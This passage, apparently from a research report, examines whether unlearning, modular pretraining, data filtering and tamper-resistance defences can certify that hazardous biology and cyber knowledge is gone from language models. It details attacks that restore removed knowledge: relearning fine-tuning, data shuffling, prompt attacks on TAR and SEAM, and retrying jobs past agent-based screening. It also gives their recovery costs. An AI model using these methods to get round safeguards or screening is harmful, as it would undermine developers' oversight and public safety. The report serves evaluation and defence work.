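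Other work from 2024 suggested that an attacker may not need related facts, since a handful of unrelated examples undid one unlearning method. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and Deeb and Roger's as evidence that a little fine-tuning can quickly restore what unlearning removed. By those results, the unlearning methods of 2024 would have failed certification at this level even if the attacker were allowed very little fine-tuning.

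### What has improved since 2024

Sondej and Yang (2025) offer an explanation for these failures in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. When they made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain weakened 84% as much. Much of the update affected what the two facts share, such as the idea of a capital. Unlearning dangerous biology would similarly damage general biology knowledge, and an attacker who trained the model on other biology would repair that damage and recover the dangerous facts too.

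In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that the attack could reverse only the unlearning done after the model's loss (its prediction error) on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Deeb and Roger had allowed general accuracy to drop by up to 5%, which would explain why so little of their unlearning survived.

CIR tries to avoid the shared damage. Before each update, it takes the activations $a$ and removes the directions that many texts have in common:

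$$a_{\text{specific}} = a-\sum_{k=0}^{K}(a\cdot p_k)\,p_k .$$

Here $p_0$ is the average direction, and $p_1$ to $p_K$ are the directions along which the activations vary most. CIR treats the gradients in the same way, then computes the update from what is left. After a held-out-facts attack, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions 80 times as much as the best older method, and on its cybersecurity questions 30 times as much. These ratios make the improvement sound larger than it is, because the older method achieved almost nothing. The original model scores about 64% on biology, so even if CIR had lowered accuracy all the way to guessing, a fall of 39 points, the older method would have lowered it by only half a point. The test also used only a fifth of the 112 biology questions, or about 22, so each question was worth more than four points.

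*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the actual scores and introduces a method called Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). MCU removes the common directions when it measures unlearning, so changes along them don't count as progress. The table shows Llama 3.1 (8B)'s accuracy on held-out facts after unlearning and again after the relearning attack. "MLP breaking", Sondej and Yang's basic unlearning objective, disrupts the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer thought to store most factual knowledge.

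| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

At a pass mark of 35%, every method in the table would pass before the attack. After the attack, only the last method would pass on all three subjects, and it lowers the MMLU score by at most 1.3 points. CIR accounts for most of the gain. MCU on its own barely helped RMU, whose cybersecurity score went back up to 53.9% with MCU and 54.6% without it.

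Xiao and colleagues also derive, from a linear approximation of training, how quickly an attack undoes a change along direction $k$. After $t$ training steps, the share undone is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t} ,$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Half the change is gone after $\ln 2/(c\,\sigma_k^2)$ steps, so a direction with one-hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long. On this account, CIR and MCU move the unlearning to places that an attacker reaches slowly. That is useful when the provider limits the number of steps. The team argues that even unlimited training would not reliably restore the smallest directions, but their experiments used a limited attack, so a certificate should not extend the result to larger budgets.

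These results fall short of a certificate in other ways. Sondej and Yang removed facts that appear in WMDP and expect that making a model safe across biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more. Xiao and colleagues did not test prompts designed to get around the unlearning. A fine-tuning customer can also run prompt searches like REBEL's on the tuned copy, so an auditor would have to test fine-tuning and prompt search together. Shankar and colleagues surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found no gradient-based method that matches a model retrained without the unwanted data.

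### Predicting relearning without an attack

Running the attack for every method, dataset and setting is expensive, and Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, looked for a shortcut. Earlier work had suggested that unlearning holds better the further it moves the weights. They argue that it matters more which weights move. For each weight, they estimate its importance $F$ for the text to forget and its importance $R$ for the text to keep, from the weight's size and how strongly each kind of text activates its input. They then compare both with the squared changes $D$ that unlearning made:

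$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D) .$$

FRAG, the forget-retain alignment gap, is high when unlearning changed mainly the weights that the forgotten text uses. The reasoning is that training changes a weight only if the training text activates its input, so an attacker who trains on other text does not change these weights. Over 30 unlearned models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much forgotten text came back, while distance had a correlation of −0.36. FRAG's correlation was still −0.74 when the team excluded models made with their own unlearning method, which they had designed around the same idea.

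An auditor could use FRAG to decide which models to attack first, but not as a substitute for attacking them. FRAG separates broad changes from selective ones much better than it ranks the broad ones. The correlations were also measured on TOFU, whose invented authors are learned through fine-tuning, so the caveat about the birthday dataset applies here too.

The same experiments show how much the attacker's choice of data matters. Chen and colleagues scored how readily a 3-billion-parameter Llama model revealed forgotten text, on a scale from 0 to 1. After RMU, the score was 0.054. Training on the text it was meant to keep raised the score to 0.123, and training on the forgotten text raised it to 0.139, but training on both raised it to 0.755. A reference model that had never seen the forgotten text reached only 0.082 after the same combined training, so nearly all of the jump came from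 knowledge that RMU had left behind. An auditor who ran only the first two attacks would have badly underestimated the combined attack.

### GRAM: keeping the knowledge in a part that comes off

The methods so far try to get knowledge out of weights that also do everything else. In July 2026 Roland and colleagues published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which gives each sensitive subject its own weights from the start of pretraining. Every layer has a large core block and several small modules, one for each subject. With $h$ for the input to the layer, the output is

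$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h)+\sum_{i} m_i\,E_i(h) ,$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads virology, the core and the virology module both work on the text. The training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. When it reads ordinary text, the core learns, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core gets used to the modules coming and going. To remove virology after training, the developer switches off its module or deletes it.

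The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The team added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They compared GRAM with data filtering, which needs a separate training run for each combination of subjects, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes the finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

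The compute ratio measures a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicts text on that subject. If an ordinary model predicts the text equally well 60% of the way through its training, the score is 0.60. GRAM scored close to filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It needed one training run, while filtering needed five.

To test whether the removal would last, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from the removed subject, about half a million tokens, and kept the version that predicted the subject best. Unlike the held-out-facts test, this one teaches the model about the subject. The filtered models serve as the reference because anything they gain must be new learning. GRAM gained about as much as they did, so switching off the module seems to leave little knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. MaxEnt had looked good before this step, but fine-tuning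 reversed most of its effect.

Removing the module probably leaves some virology knowledge in the model. In this experiment, half of the batches of virology text also updated the core, so some of that knowledge can sit outside the module. GRAM's isolation therefore has to be measured and can't be guaranteed, whereas a perfect filter would keep the text away from the model altogether. Real filters miss documents, though, and this affects GRAM less. When the team labelled only half of the training data, the removed subjects scored 0.85 under filtering and 0.60 under GRAM (lower is better). The team thinks that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

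For a certificate, the size of the test matters as much as the result. Roland and colleagues tested with half a million tokens, about one five-hundredth of what fits in one of Google's files. They chose that amount to represent a limited attacker, and they expect even filtered models to recover some ability under much larger budgets.

The budget is also hard to compare across model sizes. The team trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal held up better as they grew. If they kept the 800-million-parameter model's ratio of data to size, half a million tokens was about 20% of the text on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest, which may explain part of the improvement. The measure is also relative to an ordinary model. Larger ordinary models know more virology, so a larger model with that knowledge removed could fall further behind while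 still knowing more than a smaller one. A regulator would want scores on a fixed set of questions such as WMDP.

No one yet knows how GRAM would behave in a commercial model. The team has not tested it beyond 5 billion parameters, or after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some dangerous subjects may also overlap too much with useful ones to separate. The design is still attractive for a fine-tuning service because the provider could run customers' jobs on a version without the sensitive modules and keep a fuller version for vetted users.

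### Passing the test by resisting training

All of these tests treat a low score after fine-tuning as a sign that the knowledge is gone, but the fine-tuning may not have worked. Some defences are designed to make a model hard to train on a given subject. Deeb and Roger tested one, RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text. When they searched widely over learning rates and numbers of epochs, the model ended up as accurate as the original did after the same training. An auditor who tried only a few settings might have passed the model.

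To catch some of these cases, the auditor can check how well the model learned the four batches it was trained on, or try to teach it harmless new facts from the same field. If the model fails to learn the material it is trained on, its low score on the fifth batch is little evidence that the knowledge is gone. Even a model that learns normally could pass while keeping the knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss information if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model, because uncovering one fact would not help uncover the others. The test also needs facts that don't depend on one another, so it can't be used for skills such as writing code.

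A model that withstands every fine-tuning setting the provider offers can pass even if the knowledge remains in its weights, because the certificate covers only attacks within the stated limits. If the provider later adds a training method or widens the range of learning rates, the knowledge could return. As with API features, the certificate should therefore list the settings tested and lapse when the provider adds to them. The auditor should also test settings beyond those offered, because a model that fails just outside them has little safety margin.

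### Screening by the provider

Providers can also inspect fine-tuning jobs and refuse suspicious ones, but researchers have got harmful training data past such screening. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried a more thorough check, giving an AI agent the tuned model as well as the training data and the original model. The agent could read training examples, question both models and run a test for harmful answers. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10.

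The team ran more than 1,400 audits on eight kinds of attack and five honest jobs. With the best set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught each kind at least some of the time, including some that basic data screening had missed. But the false-alarm rate is based on only 100 audits of honest jobs, so 1% represents a single false alarm. When the threshold was set to allow none, the same agent caught only 6.2%. In a simpler version, a second agent reviewed ten audits of each job before giving a verdict. This version caught 49.4% with no false alarms and seems more robust.

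Even with a detection rate of 56.2%, most of the jobs flagged could be honest. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious (an invented figure). The agent would flag 56 of them along with 999 of the 99,900 honest jobs, so about 95% of flagged jobs would be honest. A persistent attacker can also try again, as with prompts. If the agent catches each malicious job independently with probability 0.562, the chance that at least one gets through is 44% with one attempt, 82% with three and 94% with five. The real figures depend on the attack, since the agent caught some kinds much more often than others. Banning customers after the first alarm would help only if they could not return under another name.

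The eight attacks were also attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests, but an honest laboratory might bring back removed knowledge by accident when it trains a model on its own biology papers. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. An agent looking for signs of malice could rightly clear such a job even though the tuned copy would have the dangerous knowledge.

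Checking the outcome would suit this problem better. The provider could run the certificate's own knowledge test on every tuned copy and withhold any that scores above the pass mark. It could also repeat the unlearning after the customer's training, as the WMDP paper suggested. CIR took about four minutes to unlearn 112 biology facts on one processor, so repeating the unlearning may be practical for a short list of facts, though not obviously for a whole field. Retesting can also miss harmful copies. Egler and colleagues found that some tuned models looked fairly safe on a standard test and gave harmful answers only when questioned in the way the attacker had planned.

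A certificate should count caps on data, epochs and jobs, because they limit how much training can happen and an auditor can confirm that the provider enforces them. Screening is more like a filter on a closed API, so an auditor of the model should run the relearning attacks with it switched off. A certificate for the whole service can count screening and retesting if it gives their measured detection rates and the number of attempts assumed. At the detection rate Egler and colleagues measured, a service that relied on screening alone would let through about one malicious job in every two or three.

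## What can be shown once the weights are public?

Screening, retesting and caps on training all depend on the provider holding the weights. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls, so a certificate for an open-weight model can count only the model's own resistance to attempts to recover the removed knowledge.

### What changes at release

After release, the developer also loses its filters, its logs and the ability to withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore consider suppressing knowledge plausibly effective only when users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors.

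Attackers can also share their results. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to do this, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. But once one of those few has restored the removed knowledge and posted the new weights, everyone else can download them without repeating the attack.

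As Casper and colleagues point out, researchers have mostly tested tamper resistance with fine-tuning, and less often with pruning, merging, altered activations or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). Most of the results below therefore cover only part of $A_{\text{open}}$, and a model that did well in these tests could still fail when merged with another model.

### Why no model can resist every modification

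"Any modification" includes replacing the weights altogether. Let $\theta^*$ be a set of weights of the same shape that does contain the knowledge. Overwriting $\theta$ with $\theta^*$ counts as a modification, so for an attacker with no budget limit

$$W(A_{\text{open}},\infty)\;\ge\;\mathrm{score}_K(\theta^*) ,$$

whatever the developer did to $\theta$. Nobody who already had $\theta^*$ would bother with the original model, but ordinary training on enough relevant text leads to a similar place by degrees. Casper and colleagues conclude that anti-tampering techniques can only hope to make harmful training sufficiently onerous.

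There is also a ceiling on how onerous it can get. If $C(\theta)$ is the lowest possible cost of restoring the knowledge and $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is the cost of training a comparable model from nothing, then

$$C(\theta)\le C_{\text{scratch}} ,$$

because the attacker can always discard the published weights and start again. An attacker can also skip the model and download a comparable one that already has the knowledge. The certificate would then be accurate but would protect nobody.

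The same reasoning separates knowledge removal from tamper resistance. A model that never saw a virology text has no virology in its weights and meets even Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, but anyone can still teach it the subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. A method that only removes knowledge can at best make the model as hard to teach as one that never had it. To do better, the method must also make the model hard to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on one such approach, which tries to control how quickly an attacker's training makes progress. It describes cryptographic methods and changes to the model's architecture as more promising.

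Experiments can therefore show only how many resources an attacker needs, and that amount depends heavily on whether the developer acted before or after the model learned the subject.

### Defences added after training

The best-known defence of this kind is Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. TAR starts with an unlearned model and rehearses attacks on it. The computer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack $a$, measures how much hazardous knowledge has come back, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that less will return next time. In outline, it minimises

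$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) ,$$

where $L_{\text{tamper}}$ is high if the attacked model shows the knowledge, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high if the model has lost other abilities, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The team tried 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 training steps, and called TAR the first method to prove robust under the tests they considered.

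In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with different random seeds. The TAR team had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the third brought the WMDP biology score back to about 45%. For every attack, the best of the five reruns exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original figures were within the range of the reruns, so the TAR team had reported them correctly. But an attacker can repeat the training and keep the best copy, so an auditor should do the same and report the highest score.

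RepNoise, the noise-based defence that Deeb and Roger also overcame, shared TAR's weakness. It had looked durable in a test that always presented the attacker's data in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the worst of five runs at two of the learning rates made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

Qi and colleagues found further problems with TAR:

- Training on harmless biology could restore most of the WMDP score, so an attacker didn't need dangerous text.
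- TAR's first released model scored above 45% without any attack once the team put the questions in the model's usual chat format.
- The second release fixed that fault but often gave nonsensical answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?". Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

Some of TAR's apparent strength came from unstable training during attacks. The first steps produced such large updates that they seem to have damaged the model. A steadier training run restored the knowledge much more reliably, and an attacker with the weights can use that setup.

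In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested many more models but measured something slightly different. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Five were versions of Llama 3 with a published defence. For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They excluded configurations that lowered the model's score by more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A grader rated the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

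Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The team itself also applied seven defences to three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

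Defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After the team tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Booster cut the post-attack score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might prevent some accidental damage, but an attacker with the weights can train for longer or use more harmful data.

The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can badly damage a model while making it compliant. Without the limit, one attack cut a Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A test of knowledge needs this limit less, since a broken model would not score well on WMDP. But TamperBench measures whether models still refuse harmful requests, and a model that has lost its knowledge of virology might comply and give wrong instructions. The benchmark therefore shows that refusals are easy to undo, but it is weaker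 evidence about methods that aim to remove knowledge.

Attackers may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and a newer defence called SEAM, which is meant to make a model stop working properly if someone trains it to be harmful, against two simple, well-known attacks that involve no training. On one set of harmful questions, the success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. Across all the tests, the attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

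These figures favour the attacker, because for the stronger of the two attacks a question counted as answered if any of up to 96 variants worked. But ten variants, chosen in advance on other questions, achieved on average 85% of the rate for the full set. Kuo and colleagues explain that the defences suppress refusable behaviour and leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. An auditor who tried only fine-tuning would have tested only the kind of attack that both defences were built to withstand.

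Across the field, defences also do better in their designers' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In independent tests, the best result they know of is resistance to several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. This is a reason to independently test newer methods such as MCU, which did well against its designers' own limited relearning attack.

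### Filtering the training data

Filtering has held up better, probably because a filtered model has little hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, filtered or not, on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biological threats. The stricter version removed every document this search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

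The filtered models scored near chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to rate each answer separately, and somewhat better when they were given all the options together. The team saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

They then attacked the models by training them on the 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as those with defences added afterwards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, the unlearning method that disrupts activations, but did not improve the filtered models' scores. We would expect this if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept it out.

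O'Brien and colleagues report 10,000 training steps as the longest attack the models resisted, whereas Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe 10,000 steps as the number needed to recover the lost performance. Either way, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes close to ten hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip, and costs only about $50. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Its training text, which the run went through twice, would fit in a single file on Google's fine-tuning service, so the result is also relevant to fine-tuning access.

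Good training data may cost an attacker far more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues estimate, based on what WMDP cost to make, that collecting suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous material may be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless text used as a stand-in for it. But O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how an attack weakens as its data gets worse, and an attacker who already has the data pays only for computing.

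Altering the filtered models' activations raised their scores when they could see all four answer options, but not when they had to rate each answer separately. The team suspects that this attack made the models better at guessing from the options rather than more knowledgeable. Combining fine-tuning with a relevant document in the prompt defeated every defence the team tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together. The team also tried to strengthen the filter by training on deliberately false biology, but this failed and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

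These were small research models, weaker than other open models of their size, and the team had not trained them to follow instructions. The tests covered factual knowledge but not the ability to plan or carry out a task. O'Brien and colleagues stress that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a worst-case attacker could recover.

### The cost of recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery more directly, in protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence much as a chatbot's model learns to predict words. Biologists use these models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone might misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights, and their main safeguard is filtering out viral data.

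The team trained versions of a widely used model, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version on all the data and others on data without various groups of viral proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the mildest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Each filtered model therefore had an unfiltered counterpart of the same size, so the team could define recovery exactly as matching that counterpart.

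Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the genome model's training data. In an earlier study, Black, Pannu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on the missing data, and some of its virus-related abilities improved. But without a version trained on the unfiltered data for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the original loss the fine-tuning had reversed.

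Filtering worked better in larger models. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking. The filtered model improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231, so the filter did little harm there.

The average for viral proteins combines very different results for different virus families. At 3 billion parameters, the ranking score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. It fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, even though the filter had removed influenza too. A certificate for "viral proteins" based on the average would therefore provide little evidence about influenza.

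To measure recovery, the team trained the filtered models on the missing proteins and checked how well they predicted viral sequences. The table gives the compute and dollar cost for the group of viruses on which performance took longest to recover. The dollar figures for the smaller models use the rate from the team's estimate for the largest, $4 per hour on an H100 chip. One exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ calculations.

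| Parameters | Computing needed for recovery | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | $1.00 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | $47 to $79 |

At 650 million parameters, restoring the model's predictions for proteins of viruses that the team classed as pathogens of concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6. Predictions for proteins of other human-infecting viruses and of influenza A had recovered by the first check, at a cost of $2 or less. The attack also made predictions for non-viral proteins worse, but by less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones.

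The cost rises with model size. The largest model cost three to six times as much to restore as the second largest, and had 4.6 times as many parameters. If cost stayed roughly proportional to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. This estimate extrapolates a hundredfold from protein models to a size nobody has tested, but it suggests that a determined group with the data could still afford to restore a much larger filtered model.

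Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so the data is easy to get, though Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing it. Controls on data could still help, because the models needed examples from a virus family to predict its sequences well and did not readily learn this from other families. However, they recovered some ability without viral data when trained on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap in predicting viral mutations, but only 33% on a separate set of tests. It also improved the unfiltered model, so part of the gain probably came from learning the task rather than recovering lost knowledge.

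Other limits make the exact dollar figures less certain than the overall result. The team trained each version only once, used a single architecture and trained for much less time than the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably have widened the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. They also tried only one kind of attack, so a cheaper one may exist. The AI company Scale and its academic partners report evidence that suggests this: harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biology models, where common techniques can recover it. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how such a score translates into an ability to cause harm.

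### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took a different approach before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, then measured how dangerous it became. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million but couldn't build such a model from scratch. That budget is more than 10,000 times the cost of restoring the largest protein model.

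The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, to solve hacking challenges. For comparison they used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

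The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open model. The extra training made little difference in hacking. No model completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, and these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

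Like the certificate's claim, the test concerns the highest score an attacker can reach within a budget. But the score measures dangerous capability, and the pass mark comes from what other models can do. A model could pass while retaining a great deal of hazardous biology knowledge, as long as o3 or an existing open model had as much. The training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which is sensible for finding a model's peak ability but would make WMDP useless as a later test of whether the knowledge had been removed.

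Wallace and colleagues also checked whether reducing biology data in pretraining had helped. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving a dataset may leave most facts somewhere in the training text, so it is a much weaker intervention than O'Brien and colleagues' removal of every flagged document. Wallace and colleagues add that attackers may get little quick benefit from putting the missing data back.

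They did not test that. They acknowledge that further pretraining on the documents they had filtered out might have raised the scores, and that their training sets were small and incomplete. A better attack might therefore exceed their "worst case". When comparing their model with other open models, they also underestimated how dangerous the others could become, because they did not fine-tune them in the same way.

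Comparing new open models with existing ones can also let every release pass because each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total increase in risk becomes large. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. The o3 comparison is already dated. Amazon (2026) reports that its new open-weight model Ergo scores 74.2% on DeepSWE, a programming test, while GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model much newer than o3, scores 69.2%.

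### Whether developers publish tampering tests

Few developers of open-weight models seem to publish anything comparable. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it with fine-tuning before release. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) likewise found little public evidence that developers thoroughly test what their models can do with the safeguards removed. They note that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of its Llama models' dangerous capabilities.

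The evidence from 2026 is less clear. Amazon's December 1 announcement of Ergo leads with results on programming and agent tasks, and promotes the freedom to customise the model with one's own data. A brief search found no tampering results for Ergo or Mistral Large 4. That is weak evidence, since Amazon or Mistral may have put such results in a separate safety document or kept them private.

Outsiders can fill some of this gap, because anyone can download an open model and attack it, as Hossain and colleagues did. But their results come after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. For a certificate to inform the decision to release, the developer would have to give an auditor the weights beforehand.

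## What could replace "robust to any modification" as a standard?

An auditor who gets the weights before release needs a test that some models pass and others fail. No open-weight model can pass "robust to any modification", because anyone with enough relevant text can teach a model the subject. A regulator could instead require one of three things:

- **A cost floor.** Restoring the knowledge costs at least a stated amount.
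- **Parity.** The model is no easier to teach than a reference model that never had the knowledge.
- **Low marginal risk.** The release adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

### A minimum recovery cost

A model meets a cost floor $C_{\min}$ if the cheapest successful attack the auditor finds costs at least that much:

$$\hat C(\theta)=\min\{\mathrm{cost}(a): a\in A_{\text{tested}},\ \mathrm{score}_K(a(\theta))>\tau\}\ \ge\ C_{\min} .$$

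A single attack that takes fewer resources would refute the claim, and failing to find one supports it only to the extent that the search was thorough. Maiwald and colleagues tried only fine-tuning as an attack on their filtered protein models, and editing the weights directly or supplying viral sequences in the input might take fewer resources.

Their largest model shows what the numbers look like. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model on 315 billion tokens therefore took about

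$$6\times(3\times10^{9})\times(315\times10^{9})\approx5.67\times10^{21}\ \text{calculations},$$

or 5,670 exaFLOPs. Recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, which is 0.25% to 0.42% of that.

To convert this to dollars, the team assumed that an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its peak of 989 trillion calculations per second. Under those assumptions, the whole pretraining run costs about $19,000 and recovery costs $47 to $79.

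The recovery cost also depends on which ability the auditor measures. Those figures are for predicting missing parts of viral proteins. Recovering the ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins took only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $23, and that ability would probably matter more to someone trying to alter a virus. Both sets of figures are for full recovery, and an attacker who needed less would pay less. A certificate should therefore use whichever relevant ability is cheapest to recover, and count it as recovered at a level well below full recovery.

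A floor in dollars loses value as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a calculation halved every two years, an attack that initially cost $1,000 would cost $500 after two years and about $180 after five, while copies of the model would still be circulating. Stating the floor as a number of calculations avoids this problem, though better training methods could still reduce the number an attacker needs.

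Another option is to state the floor as a share of the cost of training a comparable model from scratch:

$$\rho=\hat C(\theta)/C_{\text{scratch}} .$$

Cheaper chips lower both costs by the same factor and leave $\rho$ unchanged. But a $\rho$ of 0.3% is about $57 for the protein model and would be $300,000 for a training run costing $100 million. An auditor also can't assume that $\rho$ measured on a small model holds for a large one. In the protein models, it rose from roughly 0.1% at 150 million parameters to 0.3% at 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues note that Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in GPT-2, an older family of text models.

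A floor based on computing also ignores how hard the data is to get. This matters little for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it could matter far more for text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one attack by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset. The WMDP team shares the documents used in that attack with researchers who apply for them, so how hard they are to get would depend on who the attacker was.

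The auditor could add an estimate for data to the floor, but that part would disappear as soon as someone posted a good dataset online. Reporting the data separately would be safer, with the number of tokens, how closely they matched the removed material and who could obtain them. A reader could then see whether the protection came from the model or from the scarcity of the text.

### The most a certificate can promise

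The cost of training a comparable model from scratch caps the recovery cost, and the existence of a different open model can lower that cap. If $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of obtaining the other model and, where necessary, training it to the same level, then

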